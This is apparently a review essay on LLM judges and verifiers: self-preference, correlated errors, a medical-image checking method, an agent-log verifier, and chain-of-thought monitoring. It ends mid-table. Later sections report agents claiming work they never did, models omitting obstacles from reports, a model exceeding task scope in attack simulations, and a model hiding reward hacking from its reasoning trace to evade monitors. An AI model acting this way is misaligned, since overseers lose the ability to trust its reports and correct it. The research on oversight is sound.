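Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, asked whether even this remainder reflects self-preference. A judge that can't solve a problem may choose a wrong answer whoever wrote it. They therefore took cases where the judge's own answer was worse than a competitor's and replaced it with a similarly bad answer from another model. Self-preference is then

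excess = P(judge chooses its own bad answer) − P(judge chooses another model's bad answer)

with the same competing answer in both comparisons. If a judge chooses its own wrong answer 54% of the time and another model's wrong answer 34% of the time, only the difference of 20 points counts as self-preference.

The study reproduced four earlier experiments with 16 models and 37,448 comparisons. The table shows a few of the results, with the excess in percentage points.

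| Judge | Task | Chose its own bad answer | Excess over another model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Competition math | 32.9% | −4.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Competition math | 54.1% | +20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Code | 25.8% | +6.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Academic subjects | 65.4% | +23.3 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 |

On average, the control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. About half the cases remained statistically significant, and larger models still tended to show more bias. Some of the estimates are rough. For example, the competition-math result for Qwen2.5-72B rests on only 20 problems because the model got few wrong.

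This control changes the explanation for a judge's errors more than it changes the choice of critic. A judge that picks wrong answers because it can't solve the problem is still a poor critic of its own work. A different model helps if it can solve the problem, but a model with the same gap in its knowledge would be no better.

### Shared taste and shared beliefs

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) found no clear self-preference in a reanalysis of an earlier experiment, in which five models chose between human-written and model-written descriptions of products, scientific papers and films. Each model judged texts by all five, so Żatuchin could separate how much the judges overall liked each model's texts from how much each judge liked model-written text in general. Any remaining advantage when a model judged its own texts would be self-preference.

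This advantage averaged 1.9 percentage points over 21,828 trials, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The experiment could reliably have detected an advantage of about 3.4 points or more, so a smaller one remains possible. The models all date from 2023 and 2024. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses this as a competing interest.

The models did share a strong preference for one another's writing. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones in 77% to 95% of trials, while people chose them in 36%. Replacing one model with another would not remove this kind of bias. Models may also prefer text from their own family. In *Who Judges Matters* (Żatuchin, 2026), judges from four open-weight families favored such text by 3.4 to 8.4 points, even though they never judged their own output.

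In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed writing style from the comparison. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, then rated all the selections without knowing who had made them. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average scores. After Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, a small preference remained. When they also excluded two judges that put at least 81% of their ratings on two adjacent scores, the average difference was almost exactly zero.

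Labels had a clearer effect. On a seven-point scale, selections labeled as the judge's own averaged about 4.9, and those labeled as another model's averaged about 4.5. The actual author made almost no difference. Hiding who wrote an answer would remove this bias without changing the critic's weights.

A test of newer models suggests the opposite. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 questions from practicing physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model had written each one. Bias is the difference between the rank a model gave its own answer and the average rank the other seven gave it. If a model ranked its own answer second and the others ranked it fourth on average, the bias is two positions.

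All eight judges favored their own answers, by an average of 1.22 positions. Differences in quality can't explain this bias, because all the judges ranked the same answers. Revealing who wrote each answer slightly reduced it.

However, a medical answer reflects its author's beliefs about the right treatment. A model that holds those beliefs will tend to agree with the answer even if it doesn't recognize the writing. In the product experiment, all descriptions of an item relied on the same facts, which left less room for such agreement. This could explain why the two studies differ, though the newer models may simply be more biased. Shared beliefs do harm only when they are wrong, because a critic with the same weights will then tend to approve the mistake. Ansari and colleagues did not compare the rankings with a set of correct answers, so the harm is unclear.

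### Different models, same mistakes

A critic from another company can make the same mistakes as the model it judges. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models and four options per question, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. On the other, with 349 models and mostly ten options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

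Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on more wrong answers. Pairs of accurate models did too, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and architecture. The best available critic for a strong generator may therefore share many of the generator's mistakes.

Shared errors matter most when a critic checks an answer by solving the problem itself. If both models get the question wrong but choose different options, the critic rejects the generator's answer, though for the wrong reason. If they choose the same option, the critic accepts the error. As expected, when Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grader overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company. It underestimated stronger models because it marked their right answers wrong wherever its own answer was wrong.

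Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of such similarity called CAPA. Accurate models agree often simply because they are both right, so CAPA subtracts the agreement that independent models of the same accuracy would have:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For example, suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were independent and spread evenly over the three wrong options, they would agree on

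0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 3 ≈ 65%

of questions. If they actually agree on 75%, their CAPA is about 0.10 / 0.35 ≈ 0.28. Zero means no more agreement than expected, and one means complete agreement. The full version uses the probability that each model assigns to every option instead of only its final choice.

Goel and colleagues had nine judge models decide, without an answer key, whether answers by 39 models were correct. Judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them, even after the researchers adjusted for the models' true accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers by its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B to be correct, but only 67% of those by Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the test, Llama-3.1-70B scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%.

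In a separate comparison of 130 models, more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Question difficulty explained little of this trend. These are correlations, and Goel and colleagues note that a causal test would require making a model less similar without making it less capable.

### How much a second critic adds

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured shared errors among newer judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose the better of two responses with 91% to 93% accuracy. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, where 0 means independent errors and 1 means the judges fail on exactly the same items. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

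The effect on a pair of critics follows from the definition of correlation. If the critics accept shares q₁ and q₂ of wrong answers and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share that both accept is

q₁ × q₂ + ρ × √(q₁(1 − q₁) × q₂(1 − q₂))

Suppose the first critic accepts 20 of 100 wrong answers. The table shows how many of those 20 each possible second critic would also accept. The correlation of 0.07 is the average that Hossain and colleagues found between strong proprietary judges and small open-weight ones, and the 34% error rate is the average for those small judges.

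| Second critic | Accepts alone | Error correlation | Wrong answers that pass both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good, independent | 20% | 0 | 4 |
| Equally good, with related errors | 20% | 0.56 | 13 |
| Weaker, with mostly different errors | 34% | 0.07 | 8 |
| Same verdicts as the first | 20% | 1 | 20 |

An independent second critic would catch 16 of the 20 errors that the first one missed, but a critic with related errors would catch only seven. In this example, the weaker critic catches 12 because it tends to fail on different answers from the first. But if it also rejected 34% of right answers, a system that required approval from both critics would lose at least a third of its right answers.

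On one dataset, Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of strong judges from different companies were about as correlated (0.42 on average) as those of three Gemini models (0.40). *SynthAVE* (2026) reports a clearer benefit from using different model families in a product-labeling task, where the correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. In Song's experiment with planted errors, reviews by Claude and GPT-5.4 also overlapped less than two reviews by Claude.

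Adding more judges has a limited effect when their errors are related. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on judging how two sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. With k judges and an average error correlation of ρ, the number of independent votes that would carry the same information is approximately

k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

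The correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of judges with this correlation would be worth only 1 / 0.391 ≈ 2.6.

The panel's majority vote was 72.0% accurate, compared with 71.8% for its best member. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Some of these 51 may not be real errors, because the correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and people often disagreed about these sentences.

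A varied panel does not necessarily give better verdicts either. Hossain and colleagues added five small open-weight judges to six proprietary ones, which raised the panel's effective number of independent votes from 1.9 to 3.8 on one dataset. The mixed panel's majority vote was 91.5% accurate, compared with 90.0% for the six proprietary judges alone and 93.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 together. On a second dataset, on response safety, the mixed panel did best, with 71.3% against 68.0% for those three.

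In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was correct on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. The models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. When most of the models give the same wrong answer, a majority vote selects it, and only a more knowledgeable model or an outside source can correct it.

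## Medical image questions: when a fresh or blinded check repeats the error

The strongest evidence that a new conversation is not enough comes from questions about medical images. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues had six small open-weight models answer questions about radiology and pathology images from five datasets. Each model then judged its own answers in a fresh context that contained only the image, the question and the answer, so it was not told who had written the answer.

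On average across the 30 combinations of model and dataset, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers, and 48.5% of all their verdicts were wrong. The false acceptance rate was higher than the false rejection rate in 27 of the 30 combinations.

The verdict sometimes hardly depended on the answer being checked. Jin and colleagues took 255 cases in which the model Phi-4 had accepted an answer and replaced that answer with a different one. Phi-4 also accepted the replacement in 73.3% of these cases. When the two answers were "yes" and "no," it accepted both in 63 of 68 cases.

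### Measuring leniency toward a model's own errors

A lenient verifier does not necessarily favor its own answers. The test for favoritism had each of the six models judge the wrong answers of all six, which produced 122,364 verdicts on 20,394 answers.

Jin and colleagues report the result as an odds ratio. The odds of acceptance are a verifier's chance of accepting an answer divided by its chance of rejecting it. A verifier that accepts 60% of other models' wrong answers has odds of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. If it accepts 75% of its own wrong answers, its odds for those are 0.75/0.25 = 3, and the odds ratio is 3/1.5 = 2. A ratio of 1 would mean no favoritism.

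The six odds ratios ranged from 2.32 for Lingshu-7B to 8.53 for MedGemma. A verifier that accepts 60% of other models' errors would accept 78% of its own at the lowest ratio and 93% at the highest.

The ratios adjust for each verifier's general leniency, how readily verifiers accept each generator's errors, and differences between datasets and between questions. They measure the extra leniency when the verifier and the generator are the same model.

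The adjustment does not account for knowledge that a model lacks in both roles, and some of the effect could also be ordinary self-preference. In another test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the models favored their own answers in both groups. On average, the preference was 7.1 percentage points stronger for wrong answers (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 12.0), but individual models ranged from 26 points stronger for Gemma-4 to 7 points weaker for Phi-4.

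### Hiding the answer and changing the image

Hiding the proposed answer keeps it from swaying the verifier, but the model still reads the image in the same way. Jin and colleagues had the models solve each question again in a fresh context, without seeing their first answer. When the first answer was wrong, the new one repeated the error or was compatible with it in 79.0% of cases. In a closer study of 1,503 wrong answers, only 8.3% of the new answers were correct.

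The verifier may also accept wrong answers because it relies too little on the image. If so, false acceptances should persist after a change of image more often than correct ones. The researchers replaced each image with the most similar one from the same dataset and question type. The models still accepted 66.4% of the wrong answers they had accepted before, and 70.4% of the right ones. Ignoring the image therefore does not seem to distinguish false acceptances from correct ones. The test is imperfect because a similar image may show the same disease.

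Cropping the image to the relevant region did not clearly help the verifier either. In the 194 cases where the dataset marked that region, cropping lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 13.7 points and of right answers by 23.8 points. LOCI's generator, by contrast, answered nearly every question correctly once it had the right crop. The medical models may be misinterpreting the relevant region rather than failing to find it, although the 194 cases came from only 42 images.

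### MirageCheck: one observation decides

Jin and colleagues designed MirageCheck to replace the general question "Is this answer correct?" with a narrow question about the image. It uses the same model throughout, without further training, and rechecks only answers that the model has already accepted.

Suppose a chest X-ray shows a pale patch low in the right lung. A model is asked where the patch is and answers "upper right lung," and its first check accepts the answer.

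MirageCheck first has the model answer the question again in a fresh context, without the original answer. This time the model answers "lower right lung," which becomes the rival answer. A model call that receives both answers but not the image turns the disagreement into a neutral question: "Is the pale patch above or below the middle of the lung?"

Next, a fresh call receives the image and this question, but neither answer. It reports that the patch is below the middle, and the program saves this observation so that later steps cannot change it.

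A final call receives the observation and the two answers in random order, with no label showing which came first. It selects "lower right lung" as the better match, so MirageCheck withdraws the acceptance. If the observation had been "above the middle," the original answer would have stood. The rival answer determines what to look for but does not count as a vote.

The critic's new observation is only weakly separate evidence, because the same model makes it from the same image. *Confident but Unreliable* (2026) reports that similar small models were near chance at telling left from right on brain scans, so the critic can also get a narrow question about position wrong.

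Models can also reach the wrong verdict when they are given the evidence they need. In a test with 40 images, Jin and colleagues asked models whether a marked region lay left or right of the center, or above or below it. The models gave a correct verdict in 57% of attempts when the prompt included the coordinate that settled the question, compared with 48% when it included no coordinate and 44% when it included a correct but irrelevant one.

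### Fewer false acceptances, more false rejections

Self-Grounded Verification (SGV), from *Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025), is the best competing method that forms a view before seeing the answer. A model first describes what a good result would look like, then sees the result it must judge. Andrade, Cha and colleagues developed SGV after finding that models from more than 13 families too readily approved the work of agents on websites, computers and robots.

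The table compares the methods on the medical questions, using percentages averaged over the six models and five datasets. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, so guessing scores 50%. The false rejection rates can be calculated from the other two columns.

| Method | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Balanced accuracy |
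|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary check | 71.0 | 18.6 | 55.2 |
| SGV | 59.4 | 26.1 | 57.3 |
| MirageCheck | 44.8 | 35.5 | 59.8 |

MirageCheck's rate of accepting wrong answers was 14.6 points lower than SGV's, but its rate of rejecting right answers was about 9.5 points higher. It is stricter than SGV and only slightly better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Its balanced accuracy was lower than SGV's in six of the 30 combinations. Five of those were on MedXpert-QA, a test of expert medical reasoning, where a single visual observation may settle fewer questions.

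Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on the generator. In an earlier trial of the same idea, the check overturned 23.9% of false acceptances and 12.1% of correct ones. At these rates, if a verifier had accepted 1,000 answers and 500 were wrong, the check would overturn about 120 wrong answers and 60 right ones. If only 100 were wrong, it would overturn about 24 wrong answers and 109 right ones. The check overturns more wrong answers than right ones only when more than about a third of the accepted answers are wrong.

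Disagreement with the rival answer explains only a small part of the reduction in accepted wrong answers. On one dataset, PMC-VQA, the ordinary check accepted 72.5% of wrong answers. Withdrawing an acceptance whenever the model gave a different answer the second time lowered this to 64.9%, while the full method lowered it to 40.3%. The full method also rejected 31.4% of right answers, up from 14.8%.

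Extra compute is harder to rule out. MirageCheck used about nine calls per answer, so Jin and colleagues compared it with a majority vote over nine ordinary checks. The vote accepted 76.0% of wrong answers and MirageCheck accepted 55.8%. But fewer than half the cases had usable verdicts from every method compared. They also ran the nine checks at temperature zero, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output, so the votes were probably nearly identical. A vote over varied answers would be a stronger control. *Aha Moment Revisited* (2025) reports that models that read images gained more from such a vote than from choosing among answers by self-verification.

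The researchers also tested the blinding inside MirageCheck. On one dataset, showing the observing call the two answers raised the false acceptance rate by 3.0 points (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 5.6). Telling the last call which answer was the original raised it by 1.1 points, which was not significant. Most decisions never reached the altered steps, so these averages understate the effect on those that did. Hiding the answers seems to help when the model has a specific observation to make, though it did little when the model solved the whole question again.

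### Five rounds of feedback

False acceptances do more damage when a system uses the verdicts as feedback. Jin and colleagues ran a five-round loop in which the generator received the ordinary verifier's verdict and explanation and then answered again. Depending on the dataset, 66.9% to 96.0% of the initially wrong answers were still wrong and accepted at the end, while only 1.5% to 5.9% had become correct.

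The loop could also turn correct answers into wrong ones. In a run on two of the datasets, final accuracy fell for five of the six models, by as much as 17.2 points for Qwen3-VL-8B. The prompt's wording may have contributed, because the generator was told to give "a corrected answer" even when the verdict was "correct."

With MirageCheck in the loop, the share of initially wrong answers that the verifier accepted at least once fell from 87.7% to 42.7%. Final accuracy rose much less, from 38.6% to 41.3%, and about half of that gain came from Qwen3-VL-8B. A rejection lets the generator try again, but these models rarely found the right answer when they did. For MedGemma, the model most lenient toward its own errors, MirageCheck increased false acceptance on three of the five datasets.

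### Small models and difficult images

The six models have at most about eight billion parameters, so their error rates are weak evidence about the strongest current models. *When to Rethink* (2026) reports that stronger judges made verification more useful on general image questions. But larger models can also answer image questions mostly from the text, which means they can approve answers that way too. *MIRAGE* (2026), a separate study with a similar name, gave frontier models image benchmarks without the images. For every combination of model and benchmark, the accuracy without images was greater than the gain from adding them.

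The results also come from one domain, medical images, where checking an answer is hardly easier than finding it. A model needs much the same skill to confirm that a shadow is a tumor as to identify it unprompted. Jin and colleagues also tested five of the models on everyday images, and false acceptance was 22 to 34 points higher on the medical ones.

Checking can be much easier with everyday photos. *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how the older model LLaVA-1.5 mentioned a clock that was not in the picture, but correctly answered "No" when asked whether there was one. Checking descriptions with such questions reduced the share that mentioned nonexistent objects from 49.0% to 36.0%. The narrow question worked because the model could recognize a clock, and such questions help less when the model can't recognize what it is asked about.

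### What the design would need to show on code and proofs

With code, a computer can make the observation by running the program. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *S*, had a model write inputs on which two candidate programs were likely to differ. Their system ran both programs, and the model chose between them after seeing the outputs. Averaged over four models, this solved 57.5% of programming problems, compared with 55.6% when a model chose without running the programs on new inputs. The gain is small, and the method has a limit like MirageCheck's, because comparing outputs will not expose a bug that both programs share.

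A test can also be wrong, usually because the model that wrote it predicted the wrong output. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, state when choosing the program that passes the most tests becomes reliable. Let α be the share of tests that a correct program fails because the test is wrong. Let δ be the share that a correct program passes and a given wrong program fails. With each additional test, the correct program's lead grows on average by at least

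δ − α

If δ is 15% and α is 5%, for example, the correct program leads by at least 10 passes on average after 100 tests. If α is larger than δ, more tests may favor the wrong program.

To show that MirageCheck's design works on code, researchers would need to measure both rates on the generator's own faulty programs. The most informative cases would be bugs that the generator repeats when it writes the program again. The method should catch more of these than the same number of ordinary tests would, without rejecting many more working programs.

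A suitable observation is harder to find for proofs. A short calculation can sometimes disprove a claim, but most steps have no such simple test. Lean can check the logic only after a model has translated the proof into formal language, and the translation may contain mistakes. *LeanSide* (2026) describes such a system, which rarely passed a wrong proof but reported errors in 11 of 56 correct ones.

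Mechanical checks can find errors that models miss. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) reports that numerical tests and checks for vacuously true statements exposed faulty translations that every model judge had accepted. But showing such evidence to a judge may do little to improve its accuracy. In *ProofPatch* (2026), a model judged whether formal statements matched their originals with 84.5% accuracy, and with 84.0% accuracy when formal evidence was added to its prompt. The judge had already rejected 40 of the 47 statements that the evidence refuted or showed to be contradictory. Using the evidence to override the judge changed seven verdicts, five of them for the better.

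A convincing test on proofs would therefore focus on flaws that the model misses in every one of many fresh checks. Experts would grade the proofs beforehand, and the outside evidence would determine the verdict. The method would have to catch a substantial share of these flaws and still accept most sound proofs, including those that are hard to translate.

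## Agent tasks: what a critic misses when it cannot see the record of the work

Some faults show only in how a model did its work, so a critic that sees only the finished product will miss them. Aletheia's verifier does not need the thinking behind a proof because the proof contains the whole argument. Agents are models that use tools over many steps to complete a job, and their finished product often contains much less of what a critic needs.

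Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, give an example. A user asks a personal assistant to track February spending and update a report on savings for a house. The agent replies that the report is updated. The saved report puts the month's Amazon purchases at $1,147, and nothing about it looks wrong. But the agent's action record, a log of its tool calls and their results, shows that the account data it retrieved gave a total of $1,832.48. (Many papers call this log the execution trace, which is different from the thinking trace.)

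### How SAURON checks an agent's work

Sanayei and colleagues, from Scale AI and the University of Arizona, built a verifier called SAURON for such tasks. It judges a run against a list of criteria (30 for the house fund task). Some criteria concern the outcome, such as whether the stored savings goal is $20,000, and others the process, such as whether the agent looked at the user's Chase bank account before it reported the total.

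A small model first groups criteria that probably depend on the same evidence. For each group, a model call, the investigator, searches the action record and the final state, meaning the files and data that exist when the agent stops. Each search returns only a short excerpt, so the full record never enters the investigator's context.

The investigator can't rely on a finding until SAURON has checked it. The investigator submits each finding as a claim, with the exact location of the evidence. If the claim is that the savings goal is $20,000, a program compares that figure with the stored value. If the claim needs interpretation, it goes to an isolated checker, a separate model call that sees only the claim and the cited passage, so the investigator's reasoning can't sway it. For example, the investigator might claim that the report attributes February's overspending to one-off Amazon purchases,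 and the checker decides whether the cited passage supports that claim.

Rejected claims go back to the investigator with a reason. Another step accepts the investigator's verdict on a criterion only if verified claims support it, and any criterion still undecided when the budget runs out counts as unmet. SAURON gives its critic wide access to the generator's work but withholds the critic's reasoning from the call that checks the critic's claims.

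### What access to the record adds

For the main test, Claude Opus 4.8 carried out 100 personal-assistant tasks, and people judged the results on 2,586 criteria, about 30% of which were unmet. Sanayei and colleagues compared SAURON with four existing verifiers, all running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using F1 for finding unmet criteria. A second test used 637 pairs of runs from other tasks, with a fault inserted into only one run of each pair.

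| Verifier | What it sees besides the agent's reply | F1, process criteria | F1, outcome criteria | Inserted faults found | Clean runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAURON | Final state and record | 0.97 | 0.96 | 97% | 2% |
| Gandalf | Final state | 0.90 | 0.93 | 52% | 43% |
| Archipelago | Changes in the state | 0.88 | 0.93 | 58% | 50% |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Final state and record | 0.82 | 0.46 | 78% | 42% |
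| Autorubric | Nothing | 0.77 | 0.61 | 51% | 68% |

Across all 2,586 criteria, SAURON accepted about 3% of the unmet ones and Gandalf about 6%. Gandalf's score of 0.90 on process criteria is surprisingly high for a verifier that can't see the process. Some steps leave evidence in the final state, and a verifier can guess others from the agent's reply. But an agent could exploit such guesses by claiming work it never did. The inserted faults include fabricated claims and other attempts to look successful, and Gandalf did little better than chance on these pairs.

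A verifier also has to use the record well. Agent-as-a-Judge can read the record but still scored below Gandalf on both kinds of criteria. When Sanayei and colleagues gave Gandalf and Autorubric the full record, Gandalf found 74% of the inserted faults and flagged 7% of the clean runs, while Autorubric found 84% and flagged 13%. Both still failed where the record and the final state conflict. In one type of fault, the agent issues a command to save a change, but the stored data stays the same. Finding this fault requires comparing what the agent did with what exists afterward. Both verifiers flagged the clean runs more often than the faulty ones, while SAURON caught every fault of this type without a false alarm.

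In ablations on 860 criteria from the two tests, SAURON's F1 fell from 0.96 to 0.81 without access to the record. Part of that drop comes from the choice of criteria, which include inserted faults that can be found only in the record. Putting the whole record into the investigator's context raised F1 by 0.01 but tripled the cost. The short searches therefore save money but don't improve the verdicts, and there is no sign here that seeing everything the agent did misleads a critic.

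Removing the isolated checker lowered F1 by 0.03. This is weaker evidence for isolation than it seems, because the ablation removed the whole check along with its isolation. A test of isolation alone would keep the checker but let it read the investigator's reasoning.

Sanayei and colleagues tested their own system, SAURON, mostly on tasks from Scale AI's internal collection and on faults they had inserted themselves. They generally ran the competing verifiers with default settings. They also used TRAIL, a benchmark from another group that marks real errors in agents' records. On the larger part of TRAIL, SAURON located 73% of the marked errors, while the best competitor located 55% at about half the cost. Few of SAURON's remaining mistakes on the personal-assistant tasks came from missing evidence. It disagreed with the human judges on 65 criteria, and 62 of those disagreements were over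 how to interpret the criterion.

### When software hides the record

A critic can lose access to the record even if nobody decides to hide it. An agent may hand part of its task to another agent and receive only the result. A single tool may carry out several steps internally, or software may shorten a long history to save space. Sheshanarayana and Goli (*Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, 2026) measured how losing the record affects verdicts, using 2,203 cases from four benchmarks and seven models as verifiers.

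Sheshanarayana and Goli had each verifier judge an agent's run from the original record, then judge the same run with part of the record hidden. Of the verdicts that were correct at first, 31.0% were no longer correct when the record bundled several steps into one action, 30.9% when it hid delegated work, and 20.3% when it left out earlier history. Leaving out earlier history may have done less harm because the record kept the most recent steps, including the final tool call and its result.

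When a verdict was lost, the verifier gave either a wrong verdict or none, and the proportion of each depended on its instructions. The table shows the losses when several steps were combined into one.

| Verifier's instructions | Became wrong | Became no verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Judge directly | 15.8% | 0.7% |
| Identify the evidence, then judge | 10.6% | 24.0% |
| Identify the evidence, judge, then audit the verdict | 9.4% | 39.9% |

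Direct judging lost the fewest correct verdicts in total but produced the most wrong ones. Declining to judge when evidence is missing is arguably right, provided that someone then looks at the case. A fourth type of verifier could request the hidden steps but still lost 25.0% of its correct verdicts, so being able to consult the record does not guarantee that a verifier will do so, or do so well. These comparisons are rough because each type started from a different set of correct verdicts.

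Restoring the hidden material recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts and spoiled 5.2% of those that had survived. In a smaller experiment with two models and two benchmarks, Sheshanarayana and Goli varied how much they restored:

| Material restored | Lost verdicts recovered |
|---|---|
| None; the verifier simply judges again | 23% to 33% |
| Names and order of the actions | 34% to 54% |
| Complete record of the hidden steps | 74% to 83% |

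The first row shows that some of the losses came from unstable verdicts, not missing evidence. The difference between the other two rows shows that much of the evidence is in the details. A bare list of tools would show that the assistant had opened the Chase account, but not that the Amazon total was $1,832.48.

### What an agent did and what it reports

Software logs an agent's tool calls and their results, while the agent itself writes the message saying the work is done. The critic receives both as text, but the log is evidence it can use to check the agent's claim. SAURON's instructions enforce this distinction by forbidding the investigator to accept a criterion as met merely because the agent says it is. LOCI hid the locator's claims about its crops but still showed the critic the crops as evidence, so its opposite result, that hiding text from the critic helped, doesn't contradict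 SAURON's.

Agents' reports can mislead by omission as well as by false statements. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that its two GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. A critic that reads only the report cannot notice these omissions.

Evidence and claims are often mixed together, though. An agent writes notes, file contents and code comments, and these can end up in the record or the final state. If an agent writes in a spreadsheet that someone has checked all the totals, that is still only a claim. Sanayei and colleagues acknowledge that such text could mislead SAURON's model-based checks, and they have not tested SAURON against agents trained to exploit it. A logged result also proves only what the tool returned, as the command that saves nothing shows.

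### The thinking trace as evidence and as a claim

A thinking trace belongs in both categories. It is a record of text the model generated before acting, and it is also the model's account of why it acts, which may be incomplete or false.

A trace can reveal intent that the actions leave unclear. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether GPT-6 Astra would attack targets outside the scope of its task in simulated networks. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that the model often recognized the limits of the task in its reasoning and then went beyond them. A critic that saw only the actions couldn't have told whether the model had misunderstood its instructions.

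*Monitorability* is how well a person or another model can detect bad behavior by reading a trace. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, a review by Davies and Bearman (2026), describes several ways a readable trace can mislead. A model may settle on an answer and then invent reasons for it. The trace may also fail to reflect the computation behind the answer, or carry hidden information in its exact wording.

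Unintentional omissions from the trace may matter most for critics. In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, Duzan and Stickland (2026) gave seven reasoning models tasks such as choosing a flight or rating a job candidate, and added an irrelevant detail that shifted their answers. In one version, they told the model to act on the detail and hide its influence. In the other, the detail was a passing remark. A monitor based on GPT-5 read the traces after being told which detail to look for. It detected 60% to 94% of the shifts when the model was told to hide them, because those instructions tended to appear in the trace. With the passing remark, detection was 41 to 46 percentage points lower in two of the four types of task and 11 points lower in a third. A mistake that a generator isn't aware of is closer to the second version, so a critic that reads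 the trace may find no sign of it.

A critic can do worse when it also sees the thinking trace. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports another AISI simulation, in which GPT-6.2 Astra looked for violations by GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% of them when it saw only the action record and 51% when it also saw the full thinking trace. OpenAI published these figures without giving the number of cases or explaining the difference. Any blind spots shared by these closely related models don't alone explain the increase, because the monitor was the same in both conditions. The monitor may have accepted plausible excuses in the trace. Exame also mentions experiments in which traces exposed problems that a monitor had missed in the actions.

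A critic can check the actions twice, once alone and once with the trace, and raise an alarm if either check finds a violation. The trace then cannot cancel an alarm based on the actions alone. In the AISI simulation, this approach would have missed at most 19% of the violations, but it would have produced at least as many false alarms as either check alone.

Models are also getting better at manipulating their traces. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 Thinking followed instructions about the content of its trace only 0.3% of the time when the trace was 10,000 characters long, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*. By September, GPT-6 Astra did so in 60.9% of cases for traces of about 1,000 tokens, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, Financial Express reports. The March figure is for a different trace length, but the figures for the two newer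 models are directly comparable. Astra produced no thinking trace in some of its successful simulated attacks.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its trace. Most of the evidence that it can evade monitors comes from tests that instructed it to evade them. According to thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google's model writes readable traces by default and can often defeat monitoring when it has a motive, but doing so hurts its performance on hard tasks.

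### Reading a trace and training against it

Developers might be tempted to penalize any misbehavior that traces reveal. Google accidentally did this in a training run described in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), where a penalty for reward hacking also applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the task as intended.

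Over the run, the model discussed its shortcuts less openly but kept taking them. The share of shortcuts it left unmentioned in the trace rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. According to details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), shortcut-related terms appeared 61% less often, while features of the solutions that usually indicate a shortcut became 26% more common.

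If those features track the number of shortcuts, the model took 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. Shortcuts not mentioned in the trace rose from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80. A critic counting shortcut-related terms would have registered a large improvement even though the model was getting worse.

This was a small run and not part of any released model. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, the amount of shortcut-related wording stayed about the same, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. Google cites the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

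A simple example explains the effect. Suppose a shortcut always earns a reward of 1, while an honest attempt succeeds 40% of the time, earning 0.4 on average. The developer can subtract 0.7 from the reward either when the trace mentions the shortcut or when a test of the solution detects it.

| Behavior | No penalty | Penalty for mentioning it | Penalty for taking it |
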